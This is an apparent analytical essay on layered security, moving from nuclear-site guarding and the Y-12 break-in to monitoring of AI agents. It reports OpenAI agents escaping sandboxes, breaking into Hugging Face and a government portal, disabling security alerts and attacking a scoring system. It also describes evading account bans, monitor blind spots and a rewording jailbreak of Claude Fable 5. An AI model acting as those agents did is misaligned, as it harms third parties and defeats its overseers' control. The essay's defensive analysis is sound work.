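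Sensors sometimes miss people, so engineers at Sandia National Laboratories, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, developed a way to account for this in the calculation. They find the last point at which an alarm would still give the guards enough time, and count only the sensors up to that point. Suppose a site adds a third sensor at the door, each sensor independently detects 80% of intruders, and the guards still need four minutes.

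| Intruder's speed | Time left after alarm at outer fence | At inner fence | At door | Chance of an alarm in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As assumed | 9 min | 5 min | 2 min | 96% |
| Twice as fast | 4.5 min | 2.5 min | 1 min | 80% |
| Three times as fast | 3 min | 1.7 min | 0.7 min | 0% |

Two sensors can detect an intruder moving at the assumed speed in time for a response, and the chance that both miss is 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%. If the intruder moves twice as fast, only one sensor is still early enough. At three times the speed, no alarm comes early enough, so better sensors in the same places would not help. A site that tested only the first two speeds would have little warning of this.

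An intruder can also be stealthier than the designers assumed. If each sensor detects only 40% of such intruders, the chance of a timely alarm falls from 96% to 64%, even when the intruder moves at the speed the designers assumed. Both figures hold only if the sensors fail independently, which they won't if someone cuts a cable they share. Even after a timely alarm, the guards still have to defeat the intruder when they arrive.

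### The design basis threat

A site's designers therefore need to decide how fast, skilled and well armed an intruder they should plan for. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) makes this decision for nuclear power plants in its design basis threat. The public version describes trained attackers who carry automatic weapons and explosives, are willing to kill or die, and may have help from an insider. The NRC keeps the number of attackers and other details secret. The US Department of Energy (DOE) sets a separate threat for sites that handle nuclear weapons material.

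In 2003, after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the NRC ordered plants to prepare for a stronger attacker. It revised the public rule in 2007 to include several groups attacking from different directions, bombs delivered by boat, and cyberattacks. The rule did not make plants' guards responsible for stopping an airliner, which the NRC regarded as a job for the military and aviation security.

In a 2006 report, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, criticised how the NRC had chosen the new threat. It found that NRC staff had removed some weapons from their proposal after the nuclear industry objected. The GAO said this made it appear that the NRC had considered what the industry could reasonably defend against instead of what terrorists could do. The industry's position is understandable, since a private company cannot be expected to fight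 an army. But if a regulator assumes only attackers that plants can reasonably be expected to stop, a plant that passes every test may still be unprepared for real attackers.

### Mock attacks on nuclear sites

The NRC tests plants with force-on-force exercises. A team of mock attackers tries to reach and simulate destroying a set of equipment whose loss could damage the reactor core, and the plant's guards try to stop them. Both sides now use laser equipment to record hits. In the decade before 2001, nearly half of these exercises exposed serious weaknesses. The NRC's later reports to Congress record outright failures in only a small share of inspections.

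It is hard to know how much of that improvement would hold up in a real attack. In 2003, the GAO reported that the earlier exercises had been infrequent, that plants had put extra guards on duty for them, and that the mock attackers had neither terrorist training nor realistic weapons. Almost half the tests went badly even under these conditions, so the plants were probably weaker than the results suggested.

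Congress has since required an exercise at each plant at least every three years, and the mock attackers now train for the job. However, the industry's trade association hired Wackenhut to supply them, a security company that also guarded about half of the country's nuclear plants. Critics saw a conflict of interest, since the company would sometimes be testing its own guards. Plants also know the dates in advance, partly because other guards have to protect the reactor during the exercise. The mock attackers therefore lack surprise, one of a real attacker's main advantages.

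### The break-in at Y-12

The Y-12 National Security Complex in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, stores uranium for American nuclear weapons and had planned to spend about $150 million on security in 2012. Early on 28 July that year, three peace activists cut through three fences and reached the building that holds the enriched uranium. Oak Ridge Today (2012) names them as Greg Boertje-Obed, Megan Rice and Michael Walli. Rice was an 82-year-old nun. The three activists defaced the building and beat on its outer wall with a hammer. They sang and chanted until a single guard arrived 20 minutes later, according to *Y-12 Drops the Ball on Security Upgrades* by POGO, a group that investigates government waste.

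The DOE Office of Inspector General's *Inquiry into the Security Breach* (2012) describes how the sensors worked and the guards knew immediately that several alarms had gone off, but nobody assessed them correctly. One officer checked the area with a movable camera, which site rules did not allow for this purpose. The camera showed the intruders breaching the barriers, but the officer didn't notice them. Another silenced an alarm without looking outside. Guards who heard the hammering thought it was maintenance workers, who often turned up at night without warning. The first officer to drive over noticed the intruders only when they walked up to the vehicle and surrendered.

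In the timing model, an alarm counts as detection only if someone assesses it correctly. If sensors react to 95% of intruders but guards recognise only half of those alarms as real, the site detects fewer than half of the intruders.

The inquiry blamed "multiple system failures on several levels" rather than one careless guard. A fixed camera covering the spot had been out of order for about six months. Managers had rated cameras as less than critical, so repairs could wait, and had sent officers to check alarms in person instead. A senior official thought that too many such substitutes, combined with false alarms, might have made the guards complacent. The site had also ended nightly patrols inside the protected area and abandoned plans for an extra barrier that could have delayed the intruders. Some officials said it had dropped the barrier to save money, while another thought the building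 was strong enough without it.

Managers received a daily list of broken equipment but never worked out the faults' combined effect. One maintenance backlog had weakened several layers at once, a form of correlated failure that separate tests of each layer can miss. Two months before the break-in, an official assessment had found that the alarm system was highly likely to detect intruders, but it had not examined the rest of the site's security. Technicians who tested the cameras checked only that they sent a picture, so they missed a broken feature that would probably have exposed the intruders as soon as they entered the security zone.

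These intruders were far weaker than the attackers such a site prepares for, and they never got inside the building. We can't infer from their success how Y-12 would have done against an armed team, which guards might have taken more seriously. But an armed team would have found the same broken camera and missing barrier, and would have accomplished more in the 20 minutes.

During the follow-up inspection a month after the break-in, an inspector found a copy of the guards' written test for the next day in a patrol vehicle, according to the DOE Office of Inspector General. Oak Ridge Today's *DOE inspector finds no evidence of cheating but questions testimony* (2012) reports that investigators found no evidence that the guards' employer had tried to cheat, but doubted the testimony of contractors who denied any such intent. In 2004, the inspector general had confirmed that two guards at Y-12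 saw computer simulations of four attack scenarios before being tested on them. Managers can learn little from such tests about how guards would handle an unfamiliar attack.

### Watching a whole account

A classifier that judges one request at a time has much less evidence than the account's history contains. Anthropic's latest classifiers would refuse about 0.05% of ordinary queries, so a typical user who sends 1,000 requests would get an average of 0.5 refusals. If false refusals occur independently, the chance that such a user gets ten or more is about one in six billion. Someone running an automated search, with half of their requests blocked, would get ten in about 20 requests. A developer could therefore suspend accounts after ten blocked requests and catch the search early, while hardly ever suspending a typical user.

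The same rule would also suspend honest specialists. If the classifiers block 2% of a biologist's requests because they resemble dangerous ones, the biologist can expect 20 refusals in 1,000 requests, enough to be suspended. The developer can have someone review accounts before suspending them, but this gives the attacker more time to work.

Monitoring of this kind is the main defense against attacks such as Boundary Point Jailbreaking, which needed 660,000 queries from accounts that Anthropic had agreed not to ban. An attacker could spread the queries over many accounts. If half the queries were blocked and each account were banned after ten blocks, the attacker would need 33,000 accounts. That is a large obstacle for one person but perhaps not for a criminal group that buys stolen accounts in bulk. The developer can look for accounts that share a payment card or send nearly identical text,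 but a well-funded attacker can avoid both.

The same rule is much less useful against an attack developed elsewhere, such as the one by McKenzie and colleagues, which needed only 40 queries per harmful request once it was finished. One account that sent all 40 might still collect ten blocks, but if ten accounts sent four each, none of them would.

### Repairing the weakness

Repairing the classifier can stop more attackers than banning an account, because it can block everyone who uses the same jailbreak. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) tested how well a developer could do this after seeing only one example of each kind of jailbreak. The researchers had a language model write many variations of each example and trained an input classifier on them. The repaired classifier cut the success rate of further jailbreaks of the same kinds by a factor of more than 240, and of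 altered versions by a factor of more than 15.

This is good evidence that a developer can stop a jailbreak from spreading once it has an example. It is weaker evidence about an adaptive attacker, because the attacks came from a fixed collection that nobody redesigned to beat the repaired classifier. The developer also has to find the first example. That may take hours if someone posts it on a public forum, but a group that keeps its jailbreak private and uses it sparingly could go unnoticed for months.

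### OpenAI's four layers of monitoring

The most detailed recent account of detection and response at an AI company treats OpenAI's own agents, AI systems that carry out tasks over many steps, as the possible intruders. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a cybersecurity evaluation and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI was not running its misbehaviour monitors during that evaluation. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes how the company has since extended them to more of its work.

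The system has four layers, which it numbers from zero:

- **Activation probes (layer 0)** look for worrying patterns in the model's internal activity. OpenAI sets them to flag a lot, at the cost of false alarms.
- **A reviewer model (layer 1)** reads the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and use of tools.
- **An investigating agent (layer 2)** reads the full history and can run code to check what happened. One version looks for incidents that need someone to intervene, and another for behaviour that researchers should study.
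- **An automated investigation (layer 3)** compares the agent's record with network logs in sensitive work, before deciding whether to alert a person.

Because this is a cascade, the reviewer may never see an incident that the probes miss. OpenAI tries to reduce this risk by also sending the reviewer a random 5% of unflagged activity, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026). The sample is unlikely to include any particular missed incident. But if the probes missed 59 incidents of the same kind, there would be a 95% chance that the sample included at least one, and the company could then correct the probes. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* reports that the most advanced training runs and all internal use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, skip the probes and go straight to the reviewer.

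The later layers exist because most alarms will be false. Suppose agents carry out a million tasks a day, ten of which involve serious misbehaviour. A first layer that catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags 1% of the rest raises about 10,000 alarms, of which fewer than one in a thousand is real. People who had to check them all might soon behave like the guards at Y-12. If a second layer clears 99% of the false alarms and keeps 90% of the real ones, about 100 false alarms and eight real ones remain. A third layer of the same quality leaves about one false alarm and seven real ones. The responders can now take every alarm seriously, but the system has missed three of the ten incidents.

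### A replay and a live case

OpenAI tested its new monitoring system by replaying the recorded behaviour of the agents in the July incident. The system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped, more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI believes this would have given its staff enough time to step in, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*.

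The replay shows less than a live test would. OpenAI had strengthened the monitors after studying this incident, so they could be expected to detect it. Live agents, unlike recorded ones, might react to being watched by hiding their reasoning or working faster. One replay also can't show how many false alarms would have competed for the security team's attention that day. Diario TI points out that OpenAI carried out the reconstruction itself and that no independent check of it has been published.

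Above all, the replay tested the alarm and not the response, and an earlier alarm would have helped only if someone had acted on it. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reports that before the real incident, OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. OpenAI acknowledged in its technical report on the incident that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

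A real escape in September 2026 is better evidence. During a training run, an agent got around network restrictions and reached a public chatbot on the internet. Monitors flagged this within about 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. But the run stopped only after about two and a half hours, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*. OpenAI then revised its response procedures.

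These times can go into the same inequality as the guards' four minutes, and whether a response is fast enough depends on the harm it is meant to prevent. In the replay, the agents still needed more than 30 hours after the alarm. If OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop them, similar agents would have to work about 12 times as fast to finish first. In September, the agent had already reached the internet when the alarm sounded, so the response came too late to prevent that.

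OpenAI later found other cases in which agents had reached outside services in the same way. Mediafax reports that the monitors had underrated the seriousness of some of these. In some, the monitors took an agent's failure to find the information it was looking for as a sign that it had never got out. Similarly, the officer at Y-12 had the intruders on camera but did not notice them. OpenAI responded partly by strengthening its barriers, with blocks at two independent levels, either of which should prevent such an escape on its own.

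Some incidents took much longer to find. On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent looking for figures on public spending on medicines gained unauthorised access to an Australian government health portal. OpenAI discovered this on 11 August, almost eight weeks later, while reviewing its models' past activity. The Australian authorities said the agent had not accessed personal data. If it had, a response after eight weeks could not have undone the harm.

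### How often the monitors miss something

False alarms are easier to count than misses, because nobody knows about an incident that nobody detected. According to LLMBase's *OpenAI coding agents monitoring system tracks chain of thought for misalignment*, an earlier OpenAI monitor for coding agents flagged every interaction that employees had reported themselves, and raised about 1,000 moderate alerts for people to review. This is encouraging, but misbehaviour that employees notice is probably also easier for a monitor to detect.

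Deliberate attacks on the monitors can reveal more. RBC-Ukraine's *ИИ может взломать систему изнутри* reports that METR and Redwood Research, two outside research organisations, spent three weeks testing OpenAI's safeguards and found weaknesses. It does not say how many concerned the monitors or how serious they were.

An agent may also interfere with security alerts. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes an agent that switched them off because a user had told it not to send messages on Slack, a workplace chat service, and it took this to include the alerts. Nobody was attacking the system, but an agent or intruder trying to silence the alerts would look for the same access, so the monitors should run where the agent cannot change them.

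### When the answer itself is the harm

When OpenAI monitors its own agents, it can read their reasoning, compare it with network logs, and stop the computers they run on. A developer has less control over a customer who asks a chatbot for dangerous instructions. Suspending the account after the customer has read the answer does not stop them from using it.

The value of detection and response depends on how many answers the attacker needs. A beginner who needs help with 20 steps has to keep coming back, so suspending the account after the fifth leaves most of the work undone. A trained chemist who needs help with only two steps may have both answers before anyone looks at the account. Detection and response are therefore much less useful against the stronger attacker here, and the developer has to rely on the classifiers to stop the answer before it appears. A bank can tolerate barriers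 that fail more often because it can sometimes reverse a fraudulent payment the next day.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* lists monitoring alongside training, isolated test environments and safeguards that block actions. A good monitor and a practised response can compensate for a weak barrier when a harm takes hours to complete, provided that the alert comes early and someone acts on it. If a single answer or action completes the harm, the barrier has to hold the first time.

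## Does added effort still deter when attacks are automated?

Some layers protect a system only because getting past them takes so much tedious work that most attackers give up or look for an easier target. An attacker who uses AI agents can leave that work to software that runs day and night. These layers lose most of their value against such an attacker, while layers that set a hard limit may lose almost none.

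### Tedium and hard limits

Suppose that a network has four layers and that a skilled person needs ten days to get past each one. Software that does the same work twenty times as fast cuts the total from 40 days to

(4 × 10) / 20 = 2 days.

The designers would need 80 such layers to make the attack take 40 days again.

The same speed-up does far less against a message encrypted with a 128-bit key. Trying keys twenty times as fast saves the attacker

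log₂ 20 ≈ 4.3 bits,

which leaves a search as long as the slower attacker would have faced with a key of about 123.7 bits, still far too long to finish. The designers can more than make up the loss by adding five bits to the key.

Designers can sometimes turn a layer that only makes an attack tedious into a hard limit by limiting how often it accepts attempts. A program that tries a thousand codes a second needs ten seconds to try all 10,000 codes on a four-digit lock. If the lock accepts only five guesses an hour, the search takes up to 83 days, however fast the program is.

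A faster attack also gives staff fewer days to notice it. If they review the logs once a day and have a 5% chance of spotting the intruder each time, they have an 87% chance of doing so over 40 days but only 10% over two. Alarms triggered by individual actions are less affected, because a fast attacker may still have to perform just as many actions, though responders still have less time once the alarm sounds.

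Automation also lets more people attack. Schneier on Security's *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* argues that AI reduces the skill, cost and time needed to find and exploit flaws, which gives average criminals abilities that used to be rare. A layer that only specialists could once get past may now let less skilled attackers through.

### A simulated attack in 32 steps

AISI has measured how much of a long attack current models can carry out on their own. It built a simulated company network called The Last Ones, where a complete attack takes 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking full control of it. AISI estimates that people would need 20 hours to complete all the steps.

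AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. The model averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens, and performance was still improving at that limit.

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that by May, a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. The newer Mythos Preview also completed Cooling Tower, a second simulation focused on the technology that runs industrial equipment, in 3 of 10 attempts. No model had completed it before. Ten attempts are too few to measure the improvement precisely, but they do show that requiring 20 hours of skilled work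 no longer rules out an automated attacker.

A long chain of steps is a good defence against an attacker who makes frequent mistakes, but it weakens quickly as the attacker becomes more reliable. If all 32 steps were independent and equally hard, an attacker would need to succeed at 96.3% of them to complete the chain 30% of the time:

0.963³² ≈ 0.30.

Raising the success rate per step to 98.4% would double the completion rate to 60%. Ten more steps of the same kind would then reduce the completion rate only to about 51%.

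Neither network had active defenders, and the model was not penalized for actions that would normally set off alarms. It also started with access to the network, which a real attacker would first have to gain. AISI therefore says it cannot be sure whether Mythos Preview could attack well-defended systems. Even an unreliable alarm might change the result substantially. If each step had a 5% chance of getting the attacker thrown out, the 60% completion rate would fall to about 12%. With a 1% chance, it would still be about 43%. AISI's results are good evidence against relying on tedium alone, but they provide little evidence about monitored layers. The institute plans to add monitoring and real-time response to future simulations.

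AISI also tests models on shorter hacking tasks, measuring each task's length by how long it takes a human expert. In February 2026, it estimated that the length of task the best models can complete 80% of the time had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, a rate of almost sixfold per year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend, although AISI can't measure the best models well because it has only six tasks of eight hours or more. A designer who expects a layer to take an attacker a day of expert work may have to revise that estimate within months.

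### The break-in at Hugging Face

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face provides evidence from a real company with real defenders. OpenAI was using a set of tasks called ExploitGym to test how well its models could find and exploit software flaws. To measure the models' full ability, it had switched off the classifiers that stop customers from using them for serious hacking.

Other safeguards remained. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer that was supposed to have no open access to the internet. Agents in different sandboxes were not supposed to communicate. Agents could install software through an internal service, which fetched it from the internet. A security tool monitored the research network, and on-call staff handled its alarms.

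The table follows the dates in OpenAI's technical report and in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

| Date | What the agents did | What the defenders did |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Reached the internet during training | An OpenAI team noticed at about this time, but the leaders of the later response did not grasp its significance |
| 27 June | Explored the research network | An alarm sounded, and on-call staff let the test continue |
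| 4–5 July | Caused the software service to fail after gaining administrator rights | After another alarm, OpenAI shut the service down, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the flaws it knew about |
| 8 July | Reached the internet again, a day after testing resumed | OpenAI did not recognise the escape |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face detected the intrusion and later disclosed it on 16 July |
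| 19–20 July | Gained administrator rights over an OpenAI research cluster | A third alarm led OpenAI to stop the tests and discover its connection to the break-in |

The agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and copied four private code repositories. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes the company's finding that the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets apparently connected to hacking tests.

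*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examines how the agents worked together. It counts about 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 that joined the attack. Wijk and Cotra, of METR, and Greenblatt, of Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI chose the dates they could study and could redact their findings, though they say they noted every important redaction. They did not check OpenAI's own report.

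### Which alarms worked

OpenAI's first alarm came two weeks before the break-in, so the attacker's speed does not explain why the company failed to prevent it. Staff traced the activity to the test and decided not to stop it. OpenAI's later replay of the incident suggests its new monitors would have raised a more specific alarm, but the company could have acted on the one it had in June.

The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses two months before major hack* reports that Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, an independent researcher, found evidence that OpenAI's agents had taken over two Hugging Face accounts and used them to probe the site from 13 May. The researchers who reviewed his evidence found no sign that this probing led to a breach. Wiedermann-Moeller thinks OpenAI could have prevented the July attack if it had caught the agents then.

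Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that the company's AI-assisted detection system exposed the attack by connecting separate warning signs. Accounts of the company's later timeline are less favourable. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, several layers produced warnings, but the company's systems failed to connect them or raise their priority during the attack. Tech Trenches' *The Guardrail Is Now Part of the Attack* reports instead that the system connected the warnings but failed to alert the on-call team. In both accounts, the layers produced warnings before anyone acted on them. The attack took place over a weekend, and Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious warning reaches someone within minutes on any day of the week.

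### What automation added

Hugging Face recovered records of about 17,600 actions that the agents took over four and a half days. On 11 July, the busiest day, noze counts 7,677, or about one every 11 seconds. At a minute per action, one person working eight hours a day would have needed about 37 days to perform all 17,600. A skilled person might have skipped many of the thousands that failed, but the agents worked fast enough to try unpromising routes too.

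Failed attempts usually help defenders detect an attacker, but in the Hugging Face attack they also made the intrusion harder to follow. Constellation Research's *Hugging Face OpenAI attack postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility* quotes Hugging Face as saying that the successful path was "hidden inside the noise generated by the thousands of failed ones". More alarms therefore help only if defenders can sort through them as fast as the attacker triggers them.

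The agents were also unusually persistent. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. These unsolved tasks accounted for 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. Most agents already had the answer they needed to submit, but wrongly believed the scoring program would also check how they had obtained it. Wijk and colleagues think the agents attacked mainly to learn how the scoring worked. Many agents kept working on the break-in for days, although it could not improve their scores.

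A layer deters attackers if they decide the likely reward isn't worth the work. These agents rarely stopped, and OpenAI was paying for the computing. A criminal would have to pay for it, so added effort could still deter someone who expects little profit. But the financial cost has to be high enough to deter them on its own, because automation removes the tedium. That cost can be low once someone has developed the method. AISI's automated jailbreak search, for example, cost a few hundred dollars to run.

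The agents also shared what they learned. When one found login credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed online, it posted them for the others. Some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group. Sharing between attackers can weaken a layer over months as a jailbreak spreads, but here it happened within hours, during a single attack.

OpenAI's timeline shows that the agents got past one control at a time over several weeks and kept what they had gained. OpenAI recommends several independent controls for each purpose, but it is too optimistic in assuming that a group of agents would have to get past all of them simultaneously. Independent controls would have helped more if the alarm on 27 June had led OpenAI to stop the test and check the other controls.

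### Hard limits with a way round them

OpenAI intended the sandbox to be a hard limit, since an agent with no internet connection cannot attack a company online. But the service that installed software was connected to the internet and had undiscovered flaws. Finding such a flaw takes skilled effort, so in practice the sandbox was another layer that deterred attacks by making them tedious. After the incident, OpenAI removed the service from that research environment and at first blocked all outgoing connections. This is much closer to a hard limit, but makes the environment less useful for research that needs the internet.

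A long cryptographic key protects nothing if its owner leaves it where an attacker can find it, as some Hugging Face users had done with their login credentials. According to noze, Hugging Face had also given one shared account far more access than it needed, which opened several parts of its network at once. These are ordinary errors, and SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* argues that the attack was new in its speed and autonomy but not in its methods. Tech Trenches reports that Hugging Face believes a capable person could have found the same weaknesses.

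Some limits did hold for a time. One agent obtained a server's credentials, but Hugging Face's access rules stopped it from using them to explore the wider system. Other agents got that wider access by a different route. Damage to customers was limited, probably more because of the agents' narrow aim than because of the layers. The agents had gained permission to change some of the company's code, which an attacker who wanted to do harm could have used, but Hugging Face found no unauthorised changes.

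### Defenders automate too

Hugging Face used AI agents to analyse the attackers' records, and says this took hours instead of the usual days. It first tried leading commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the work because the records were full of real attack commands. It then switched to GLM-5.2, which it could run on its own computers. The false refusals came at an unusually bad time, and safeguards meant to stop hackers hindered only the defenders because OpenAI's agents were running with reduced safeguards.

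Defenders can also find and repair flaws before anyone exploits them. Anthropic's *Defend at the pace threats now demand* reports that Mozilla used Mythos Preview to find 271 bugs that it fixed in an April release of its Firefox browser. This was more than 20 times the team's monthly average, and some of the bugs had survived decades of human review. The figure comes from the company that makes the model, and it doesn't measure how many attacks the repairs prevented. Still, it suggests that the tedium of searching old code had kept defenders as well as attackers from finding those bugs.

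For a time, models helped defenders more than attackers with security flaws. A defender has to find a flaw and repair it, whereas an attacker has to turn it into a working attack. Anthropic's April post, which skybrian-links' *Claude Mythos preview* (2026) reproduces in part, describes Claude Opus 4.6 as extremely good at finding flaws but much less effective at exploiting them. The defenders' advantage is shrinking, since AISI found that Mythos Preview could find and exploit flaws on vulnerable networks.

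The defender can also benefit from searching first with the same tools. Suppose that a program contains 100 flaws and that an attacker's search would find 20 of them. If the defender has already repaired 80% of all flaws, chosen independently of what the attacker would find, about

20 × (1 − 0.8) = 4

of the attacker's 20 remain, and one may be enough. If both sides use the same model in the same way, the defender will probably have repaired nearly all of those 20, even without finding many of the other 80. Correlation between layers helps an attacker, but correlation between the two sides' searches helps whichever side goes first. The defender loses this advantage if the attacker has a better model or a larger budget, or if users are slow to install the repair.

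Searching once is not enough, because people introduce new mistakes whenever they change a system. OpenAI recommends that organisations continually attack their own systems with AI agents to check that the limits they rely on still work. This would be especially useful for finding errors such as Hugging Face's shared account, which software suppliers can't fix for their customers.

### Which side gains more

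Nobody has directly measured whether added effort still deters automated attacks. AISI's simulations had no defenders, Mozilla's repairs did not involve attackers, and the Hugging Face break-in was a single case with an unusual attacker. Schneier on Security's article on autonomous hacking accepts that AI will help both attackers and defenders but leaves open which it will help more.

The strongest reason to expect attackers to gain more is that they can choose where to search. *Tipping the Scales* (2025) warns that defenders may be unable to afford the best AI for everything they have to protect, while attackers can still afford to use it on one part. It compares this with the economics of human hacking, which already favour the attacker. For example, if a thorough search costs $1,000 per system, a company with 1,000 systems must spend $1 million to check them all, while an attacker can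 check ten for $10,000.

This argument is weaker for software with many users. Mozilla can pay for one search of Firefox for flaws and protect everyone who installs the update, at a tiny cost per user. The argument is stronger for passwords, permissions and network settings, which each organisation has to check for itself. A large software company may therefore gain from automation while a hospital or small business that uses its products falls further behind.

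Timing may matter as much as the effort demanded of attackers. Anthropic expects these attacking abilities to become widely available within months, and urges defenders to strengthen their systems before then. Its reasoning is plausible, although it sells tools for this purpose. Defenders who use that time to find and fix old flaws will permanently remove some of the attacker's options. If they only add a few more days of tedious work for the attacker, they will have to add more when the next model arrives.

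## When does a partial bypass count as a failure?

Developers who rely on several layers of safeguards expect attackers to get past some of them, so they need a way to tell a tolerable bypass from a serious one. In June 2026, Anthropic and the US government disagreed about whether a bypass was serious, and as a result one of the most capable AI models in the world was offline for more than two weeks.

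### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive work. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public after training it to refuse dangerous requests and adding classifiers to block them, and later analyzed how people had used it.

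Researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, found a way past some of these safeguards. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the problem with the White House on 11 June, according to NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act Against Anthropic's AI*. Officials then tried to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. on 12 June and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026).

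The export-control order arrived at 5:21 that afternoon. It barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national, including its own foreign employees, access to either model without a licence, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone that evening. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government let a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

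### What the bypass obtained

Katie Moussouris, who runs the company Luta Security, read Amazon's paper at Anthropic's request. She believed she was the only outside expert who had, and she told The Atlantic, in an interview that Willison quotes, that Anthropic was not paying her. According to her account in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, the researchers asked Fable to review software with publicly known flaws, and new code in which they had planted flaws, for security issues. Fable refused, but when they asked it to "fix this code" instead, it did. After several manual steps, they had scripts that tested the repairs.

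Anthropic describes this similarly but adds that in one case Fable produced code showing how to exploit a flaw. That code may be one of the scripts Moussouris describes, since a common way to test a repair is to try to trigger the flaw. Anthropic gave the same tasks to other models. Several weaker ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws, and every model Anthropic tested could produce the exploit, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5.

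Officials maintained that the bypass unlocked dangerous cyber capabilities, according to Fortune (2026). That can be true even if the same information was available elsewhere. The parties disagreed mainly about whether Anthropic should be held responsible for help that an attacker could have got from another model.

### The government's reasons

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter gave no reason for the restrictions. It cited laws on civilian technology that an adversary's military could use for intelligence, according to Business Standard's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. Most of the government's case has come from unnamed officials and from David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump. Sacks accused Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, of dismissing the jailbreak as minor and refusing to fix it, according to Semafor's *White House’s export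 limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*. A senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in handling the problem, as Lawrence (2026) reports in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*.

The complaint about Anthropic's response is reasonable in principle, because a developer who expects bypasses has to be willing to repair them, or the later layers are worth little. But Anthropic says it had received only verbal evidence of the jailbreak by 12 June, and its source told Axios that the government gave no details of the threat when it set the 90-minute deadline.

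Officials also suspected that a China-linked group had already used the method, according to Financial Express' *How an Amazon warning likely triggered US crackdown on Anthropic’s AI model*. The basis for this suspicion is unclear, and Anthropic says nobody in the White House raised it with the company. CyberScoop reports that Senator Mark Warner questioned whether security was the real motive, given the administration's hostility to Anthropic.

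### Anthropic's defence

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) argues that a narrow bypass is no reason to recall a model. The company had written at launch that it expected some narrow bypasses. It aimed to keep jailbreaks either narrow or very expensive to produce, and to catch successful attacks by monitoring, for which it keeps customers' data for 30 days. Testers from the company, the US government, AISI and private firms had spent thousands of hours on the safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak. The statement argues that no developer could release a new model if every narrow bypass led to a recall.

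Anthropic blocks many requests that are probably harmless as well as those it considers dangerous, so that a request its classifiers let through by a small error is still unlikely to be dangerous. It calls this precaution the safety margin and made it much larger for Fable than for earlier models. A minor jailbreak gets answers only to requests within the margin. A narrow harmful jailbreak obtains one specific kind of dangerous help, and a universal one obtains many kinds. Anthropic considers Amazon's bypass minor.

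A simple count of bypasses is misleading when safeguards block some harmless requests as a safety margin. Anthropic widened that margin, which gave testers more harmless requests to get past the safeguards. A less cautious developer would have let Fable review the code when first asked, and Amazon would have had no bypass to report.

However, the exploit is hard to place in the margin. After Fable's return, Anthropic published a list of blocked activities with exploit development among the high-risk ones, which the classifiers are supposed to stop. The company's better argument is that Haiku 4.5 could write the same exploit. That argument is incomplete, because weaker models matched Fable only on Amazon's samples. The same request might have led Fable to find harder flaws in other code, which those models would have missed.

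Officials could also have treated the bypass as evidence about the safeguards, regardless of the harm it did. If simple rewording got past them within days of launch, a hostile government's specialists might get much further. That is a fair reason to test the model urgently but a weaker reason to recall it, because getting through the outer margin is little evidence of how well the classifiers block the most dangerous requests.

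### What outside researchers thought

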